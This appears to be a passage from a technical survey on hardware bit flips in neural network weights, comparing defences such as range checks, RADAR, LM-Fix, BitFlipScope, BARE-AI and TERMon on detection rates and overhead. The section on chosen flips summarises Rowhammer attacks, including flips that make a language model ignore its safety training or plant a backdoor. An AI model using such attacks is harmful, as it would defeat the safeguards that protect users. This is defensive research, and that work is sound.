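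SAVE increased the time per inference by 8% on average, compared with less than 3% for the weight check in the drone studies. The increase was 10% to 15% for an image classifier with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which have a smaller share of robust bits. SAVE also used 20% more of the main processor's capacity. The range check limits this overhead. Together with ignoring robust bits, it reduced verification work by 71%.

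In simulations with up to 4,096 bit flips, SAVE kept accuracy within about 1% of normal, whereas an unprotected network could fail after three. Even if all 4,096 flips hit the weights of ResNet-50, one of the networks tested, the bit error rate (BER) would be only about 5 × 10⁻⁶. These results therefore don't show how SAVE would perform at a BER of 0.01, where it would find errors in every layer.

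The comparison is also unfair to ECC. Zheng and colleagues count ECC as a complete failure whenever two or more bits are wrong. That is right when two wrong bits are in the same word, as they often are in a burst, but ECC repairs two flips in different words. It would correct nearly all scattered flips at the rates in this test.

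## Language models and deliberate attacks

Many language models store their weights as 8-bit integers that fill the whole 8-bit range, so no bit flip can push a weight out of its allowed interval. In wider formats, a range check still misses harmful flips that leave the weight inside the interval. Random faults sometimes produce such flips in language models, and an attacker can choose them.

### Rare failures from random flips

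Researchers usually measure damage to a language model by its perplexity. The model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. If P(xᵢ) is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, the perplexity over N tokens is

exp(−(1/N) · Σ ln P(xᵢ)).

If the model gave three tokens in a row probabilities of ½, ¼ and ⅛, its perplexity is 4, which means it was on average as uncertain as if it had to pick from four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

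In *Rotated Robustness*, Liu and Chen (2026) flipped random bits in OPT-125M, a small language model with 8-bit weights, at a bit error rate (BER) of 0.0003. Perplexity stayed near normal in most of their 500 runs but exceeded 100 in 26 of them. In the 100-run window they plot, five runs exceeded 100, and the worst reached 6,442.

OPT-125M has about 85 million weights of the kind Liu and Chen tested, so each run contained about 200,000 flips. To find out which flips mattered, they narrowed down the set in some of the failed runs and replayed the remaining ones separately. They found that some flips could ruin the model on their own.

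If each failed run was caused by a flip in a single critical bit, a failure rate of 5.2% implies that about 180 of the model's 680 million weight bits are critical. A single random flip would have about a 1 in 4 million chance of hitting one of them. At a bit error rate of 0.0003, ordinary error-correcting codes (ECC) would repair about 98% of independent flips, which would reduce the failure rate to roughly 0.1%. The failures therefore mainly matter for memory without ECC, or for faults that ECC can't correct.

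### Large activations

In the failures that Liu and Chen traced, the critical weights all multiplied the same input, channel 706. In the layer they plot, this activation reaches about 6, while those around it mostly stay between −0.2 and 0.2. If a flip changes the weight between input j and output k by ΔW, the output for token i changes by

Δy = xᵢⱼ · ΔW,

where xᵢⱼ is the activation. The formula contains the change in the weight and the size of the input, but not the size of the weight itself. A tiny weight can therefore be critical if its input is large.

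Suppose an 8-bit layer has a scale of 0.01, so that flipping a weight's sign bit changes the weight by 1.28. This changes the output by 0.256 on an ordinary channel with an input of 0.2, and by 7.68, or 30 times as much, on channel 706 with an input of 6. Even a flip that changes a weight on channel 706 by only four steps (0.04) changes the output by 0.24, almost as much as a sign-bit flip on the ordinary channel.

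A range check can therefore catch the less harmful of two flips and miss the more harmful one. In the Q(1,4,11) layer with bounds of ±0.66, it catches a flip from 0.05 to 8.05 but misses one from 0.05 to 0.55. If the first weight has an input of 0.2 and the second an input of 6, the caught flip adds 1.6 to the sum and the missed flip adds 3.

One remedy would be for the device to keep a copy of the weights that multiply the largest activations and restore any weight that differs from its copy. The layer that Liu and Chen plot has 768 input channels, so a copy of the weights for one channel would take only 0.13% of the layer's memory.

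Liu and Chen instead spread each large activation over many channels. Let X be the activations, W the weights and Q a matrix that rotates or reflects a vector without changing its length. Multiplying Q by its transpose Qᵀ gives the identity matrix, so

XW = (XQ)(QᵀW).

The device stores QᵀW in place of W and applies Q to the activations as it runs. This leaves the result unchanged, apart from rounding. If Q spreads an activation of 6 evenly over all 768 channels, each receives about 0.22, close to the size of an ordinary activation. To save time, the method mixes the most sensitive channels across the whole layer and the others in smaller groups. CREATE also rotates its activations, but to allow a tighter bound on sums.

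The rotation replaces the few very large errors that a flip causes with many moderate ones, which a network is much more likely to tolerate. For weight changes of a given size, the mean squared error over all channels stays the same, because the rotation preserves the sum of the squared activations.

Liu and Chen report no failures in 1,000 runs with random flips, which suggests a failure rate below about 0.3%. On Nvidia's H200 GPU, the method made the model 5.2% to 14.1% slower at reading a prompt and 0.5% to 9.8% slower at producing a token. It added less than 0.6% to storage. The method raises no alarm, so the wrong weights stay in memory. It also does not cover the word embeddings, the normalisation weights or the scale factors, although one faulty scale factor distorts a whole group of weights.

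### Large weights

Some networks depend heavily on a few large weights. Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, tested sign flips, which change a weight w to −w. In many of their 48 image classifiers, 100,000 random sign flips did little harm, but a few flips in large weights often ruined the network. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a language model with about 30 billion parameters, two chosen sign flips reduced accuracy from 78% to 0%.

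These experiments are indirect evidence about skipping, because flipping a weight's sign changes its product by twice as much as skipping the weight does. But they weaken the main argument for skipping, that most weights are near zero, because it describes typical weights and not the rare ones that the network depends on. Skipping a weight of 0.6 with an input of 6 removes 3.6 from the sum, whereas skipping a weight of 0.05 with an input of 0.2 removes 0.01.

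Clamping preserves these weights much better than skipping, unless the flip sends them past the opposite bound. In floating point with symmetric bounds, a single bit flip cannot do this, because flipping the sign leaves the weight in range.

An exact repair is also possible for many language models, which often store their weights in bfloat16. If all the clean weights in a layer are smaller than 2 in absolute value, a 1 in the top exponent bit is always a fault, and changing it back to 0 restores the weight exactly. This repair needs no stored bounds, but it can't correct flips in other bits.

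In 8-bit formats, a large weight makes bit flips more damaging in the other weights that share its scale. Suppose all the weights in such a group lie between −0.05 and 0.05, except for one at 2. Without the large weight, the scale could be about 0.0004, and no flip could change a weight by more than about 0.05. With the large weight, the scale has to be about 0.016, and a sign-bit flip changes a weight by about 2. An ordinary weight can then become as large as the largest one and still be inside the interval that the range check allows.

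*BARE-AI* (Rahaman, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2026) describes an existing conversion method that avoids much of this problem by handling rare large values in 16 bits, while still performing more than 99.9% of the matrix operations in 8 bits. A designer could set separate intervals for the 16-bit and 8-bit weights. For a range check to catch anything in the 8-bit weights, some of the values that 8 bits can represent would still have to fall outside their interval.

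### Flips that an attacker chooses

An attacker who can alter memory can target critical bits instead of waiting for a random flip to hit one. In the best-known method, Rowhammer, a program accesses some rows of memory so often that bits in neighbouring rows flip. Tahmasivand and colleagues cite experiments on GPU memory that took about 30 hours per memory bank to produce one effective flip, and they note that attackers have found ways around ECC.

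A few chosen flips can still ruin a model's accuracy. *RADAR* reports that 100 random flips lowered an image classifier's accuracy by less than 1%, while 13 chosen flips in ResNet-18 reduced it to below 0.2%. *BitFlipScope* describes an attack in which three flips reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit, 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model from 67.3% to 0%. A range check would have missed all three if those weights filled the 8-bit range.

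In wider formats, an attacker can choose changes that keep weights in range. The simplest example is a sign flip, which doesn't change the size of the weight, so with symmetric bounds −0.6 passes whenever 0.6 does. Anyone who can read the weights can also work out the bounds. A range check therefore works mainly because many of the most harmful random faults produce extremely large values, which an attacker has no reason to produce.

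Galil and colleagues suggest protecting the signs of the most vulnerable weights. For a network with a million 16-bit weights, storing the signs and positions of the largest 1% would take about 210,000 bits, or 1.3% of the memory. This would protect those weights against sign flips but not against other changes within the interval.

Some attackers want the model to keep working. Tahmasivand and colleagues cite attacks that use between 5 and 25 flips to make a language model ignore its safety training. Liu and Chen mention another in which one flip plants a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only on certain inputs. A model altered in either way may still have a normal perplexity on ordinary text, so a defence that relies on a drop in performance may not detect the attack in time.

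### Comparing weights with a stored record

The oldest of the alternatives is *RADAR* (2021), which divides 8-bit weights into groups and stores two check bits for each. If M is the sum of the weights in a group, the check bits are

⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2.

In other words, each check bit records whether M, divided by 256 or 128 and rounded down, is odd or even.

For example, the weights 11, −20, 5 and 30 add up to 26, so both check bits are 0. If the sign bit of 11 flips, the weight becomes −117, the sum falls to −102 and both check bits become 1. The device detects the mismatch, even though −117 is a valid 8-bit value. If the bit worth 64 flips instead, 11 becomes 75 and the sum becomes 90, so both check bits stay at 0 and the flip goes undetected. On average, the method catches about half of the flips in bits worth 64, a quarter of those in bits worth 32 and almost none of those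 in bits worth 1.

Two sign-bit flips in opposite directions cancel out in a plain sum of weights. To make this harder to exploit, the device uses a secret key to decide which weights to negate before adding them, and it builds each group from weights that lie far apart in memory. On average, it detected about 96% of deliberately chosen flips in ResNet-18.

With groups of 512 weights, the check bits for ResNet-18 take 5.6 kilobytes, which fits in protected memory on the chip. Ten chosen bit flips reduced the network's accuracy from 69.79% to 0.18%, and zeroing the flagged groups raised it to 60.69%. Groups of 128 raised it to 66.33% but need four times as much storage. The paper's summary gives the recovered accuracy as above 69%, but the detailed results don't support that figure.

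This approach would be harder to use for a language model. With groups of 512 weights, a model with 8 billion weights would need about 4 megabytes of check bits, which would fill most of the small safe region that SAVE relies on in Nvidia's Orin. Zeroing is also riskier, because each alarm zeroes 512 weights, and one of them may be critical.

LM-Fix, a system for language models by Tahmasivand and colleagues, tests the model's output instead of its weights. After each prompt, it runs the model on a fixed test input and compares the last layer's output with a stored reference. The two must match exactly, so any flip that changes this output raises an alarm, even if the weight stays in range. This works only if the hardware always gives the same result for the same calculation.

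Tahmasivand and colleagues injected 500,000 single flips into each of ten models. The share they detected depends on the length of the test input:

| Length of test input | Single flips detected | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 8.1% to 47.6% | 0.3% to 0.7% |
| 10 tokens | 65.8% to 96.7% | 0.5% to 0.9% |
| 200 tokens | 91.1% to 99.8% | 1.0% to 7.7% |
| 1,000 tokens | 96.8% to 99.9% | 3.5% to 28.9% |

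Longer inputs work better partly because more tokens produce more varied activations. Under the formula for Δy, a change in the weight has no effect if the activation is zero for every token in the test, and rounding may hide the effect if the activation is small. The highest rate at 200 tokens, 99.8%, came from the 8-bit version of Phi 4 mini, the kind of model for which a range check is least useful. The flips that the system missed were mostly in low-order bits.

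It also detected all the published safety attacks that Tahmasivand and colleagues tried on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, but those attacks weren't designed to avoid it. *BitFlipScope* objects that an attacker who adapts to the method could exploit the fixed test input, which may leave some parts of the network unused. A device could reduce this risk by choosing at random from a secret set of test inputs, since each reference takes up less than a kilobyte.

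*BitFlipScope* (2025) focuses on finding the damage after a fault. A language model is a series of blocks, each of which adds its result to a running set of values. If a clean copy of the model is available, the method runs both versions and looks for the block where their activations diverge. It then compares only a small part of the weights and restores the ones that differ. This can repair an in-range flip exactly if the flip changes the activations enough to reveal the block.

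Without a clean copy, the method multiplies each block's contribution by eight factors between 0.6 and 1.4 and measures how the model's error on known text changes. If hᵢ is the set of values that enters block i and Fᵢ(hᵢ) is what the block adds, the scaled result is

hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + α·Fᵢ(hᵢ),

where α is the factor. The method adds up the absolute changes in error for each block and flags a block whose total is far above the median. It then scales down that block's contribution. This reduces the influence of the faulty weight, but it also weakens all the correct weights in the block.

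A model with 32 blocks would need 256 such evaluations, so this test is for diagnosis after an alarm rather than for every prompt. It can find an in-range flip only if the flip makes its block unusually sensitive, which a backdoor that has no effect on ordinary text might not do.

### Watching the network's behaviour

BARE-AI (2026), the system by Rahaman and colleagues, uses counters built into the chip to record statistics of each layer's activations, such as the share of zeros, how heavy the distribution's tails are and the drift from a stored profile. A classifier trained on clean and corrupted runs detects whether the model has changed. The system then looks for the layers whose statistics have shifted most.

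Detection accuracy depends on the type of bit flipped. For 32-bit floating point, Rahaman and colleagues report 95% to 98% for exponent flips, 90% to 93% for sign flips and 70% to 75% for mantissa flips. The sign-flip result is the most relevant here because a range check with symmetric bounds detects no sign flips. They also tested attacks designed to keep the statistics normal, and the detector's accuracy was at least 93.8%.

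But these figures come from a large software classifier on a GPU. The chip design contains a much smaller network, with layers of 16, 8 and 4 units, trained to imitate that classifier. The reported overhead of about 3% more energy and 10% more time is for the small network, and the paper doesn't report that network's accuracy separately.

To repair a flagged layer, the system calculates how far each weight lies from the layer's clean mean μ, in units of the clean standard deviation σ:

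z = (w − μ)/σ.

If the absolute value of z exceeds a threshold, the filter replaces the weight with μ. This is close to skipping the weight, because the mean of most layers is near zero. With such a mean, a sign flip hardly changes the absolute value of z, so Rahaman and colleagues' claim that sign flips in large weights produce exactly the kind of outlier this filter catches is misleading. If μ is 0 and σ is 0.1, a clean weight of 0.6 has a z of 6 before the flip and −6 after it. With a threshold of 4, the filter would reset the weight in both cases, along with every other clean weight in the flagged layer whose absolute value exceeds 0.4. EPSILON's layer statistics create a similar problem.

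This may be one reason the repair works poorly in language models. Rahaman and colleagues blame the depth of these models, in which errors accumulate, and the fact that the mean isn't the original value. The table shows the accuracy they report before and after repair.

| Model | Flips | Clean | After attack | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 20 | 75.3% | 5.2% | 72.5% |
| BERT-Large | 200 | 91.0% | 1.25% | 9% |
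| Llama-3.2-1B | 100 | 67.3% | 22.0% | 27.0% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 100 | 67.8% | 15.0% | 28.0% |
| ResNet-18, sign flips in large weights | 100 | 93.1% | 29.3% | 46.9% |
| ViT-B, sign flips in large weights | 100 | 81.2% | 24.9% | 41.8% |

The last two rows are image networks, yet the repair recovered less than a third of their lost accuracy. This fits the idea that removing a large weight is harmful in itself. Elsewhere, the paper reports a "recovery accuracy" of 94.1% and 93.8% for the same two networks after attacks with the same effect. Both figures exceed the networks' clean accuracy, so they must measure something else.

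Rahaman and colleagues also compare BARE-AI with Ranger, which clamps activations. With 1,000 bit flips, they report detection rates of about 93% for BARE-AI and 78.5% for Ranger. The comparison is hard to interpret because the original Ranger raises no alarms, and they don't explain how they turned it into a detector.

*TERMon* (Sateesan and Dushku, 2026) applies range checks to the behaviour of an image classifier. Its monitor tracks eight numbers: the mean and spread of the input, three summaries of the activations, and three measures of the network's confidence. It stores the normal range of each number for each class the network can predict. If any number falls outside its range for the predicted class, the monitor flags the result but makes no repairs. The ranges and match patterns take up 5,760 bits.

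The monitor's main advantage is that it mostly ignores harmless faults. Among 18 corrupted versions of a small classifier with 32-bit weights, eight had normal accuracy, and the monitor flagged about 1% of their results, the same as for the undamaged network. The other ten lost between 49.6 and 73.7 percentage points of accuracy, and the monitor flagged 66.5% to 100% of their results. This comes close to the original aim of Wan and colleagues, who wanted to react only to faults that matter.

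Several of the versions share the same damaging fault, because Sateesan and Dushku made them by adding flips cumulatively along three sequences. They therefore provide less evidence than the same number of independent versions would. Random flips in 8-bit integer weights did too little harm to test the monitor. Sateesan and Dushku also exclude attackers who try to keep the eight numbers in range, so the results don't show how the monitor would handle deliberately chosen sign flips.

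A false-alarm rate of 1% is too high for a device that processes ten images per second, because it would cause an alarm about every ten seconds. The monitor therefore waits until it has flagged two of the last three results. If p is the chance of flagging one result and the flags are independent, the chance of an alarm in any three results is

3p²(1 − p) + p³,

or about 0.03% for a healthy network. A stricter rule of four in six would cause only one false alarm in 9.2 million results, which is about 11 days at this speed. Consecutive camera images resemble each other, though, so real false alarms would tend to come in groups.

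### Which methods catch an in-range flip

The table compares these methods with a range check that skips outliers.

| Method | What it stores | Repair | Response to in-range flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range check | Two bounds per layer | Sets the weight to zero | Misses them |
| *RADAR* | Two bits per group of weights | Sets the group to zero | Catches most top-bit flips in 8-bit weights, fewer in lower bits |
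| *LM-Fix* | Under 1 KB to detect, 1.9% to 5% of the model's memory to repair | Exact, for up to 50 weights per layer | Catches them if they change the test output |
| *BitFlipScope*, with a clean model | The clean model | Exact | Catches them if they change the activations |
| *BitFlipScope*, without one | No reference model | Scales the block down | Catches them only if the block stands out |
| *BARE-AI* | Activation statistics, and the mean and spread of each layer's weights | Sets extreme weights to the mean | Catches most sign flips |
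| *TERMon* | 5,760 bits | None | Catches them only if behaviour leaves its normal range |

All these methods need a safe place for their own data. Rahaman and colleagues point out that Rowhammer affects main memory but not the small memories on the processor chip, where a few kilobytes of reference data would fit. The bounds of a range check take up even less space, so a designer can protect them from Rowhammer by storing them there, with almost no overhead.

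A device could also combine a range check with an exact test such as LM-Fix. The range check can stop a huge weight before the network uses it, while LM-Fix finds most in-range changes but needs an extra run of the model. Since Rowhammer may take hours to produce a useful flip, Tahmasivand and colleagues suggest that the exact test can run at intervals. This reduces the extra computation, but the model may give wrong answers between a successful flip and the next test.
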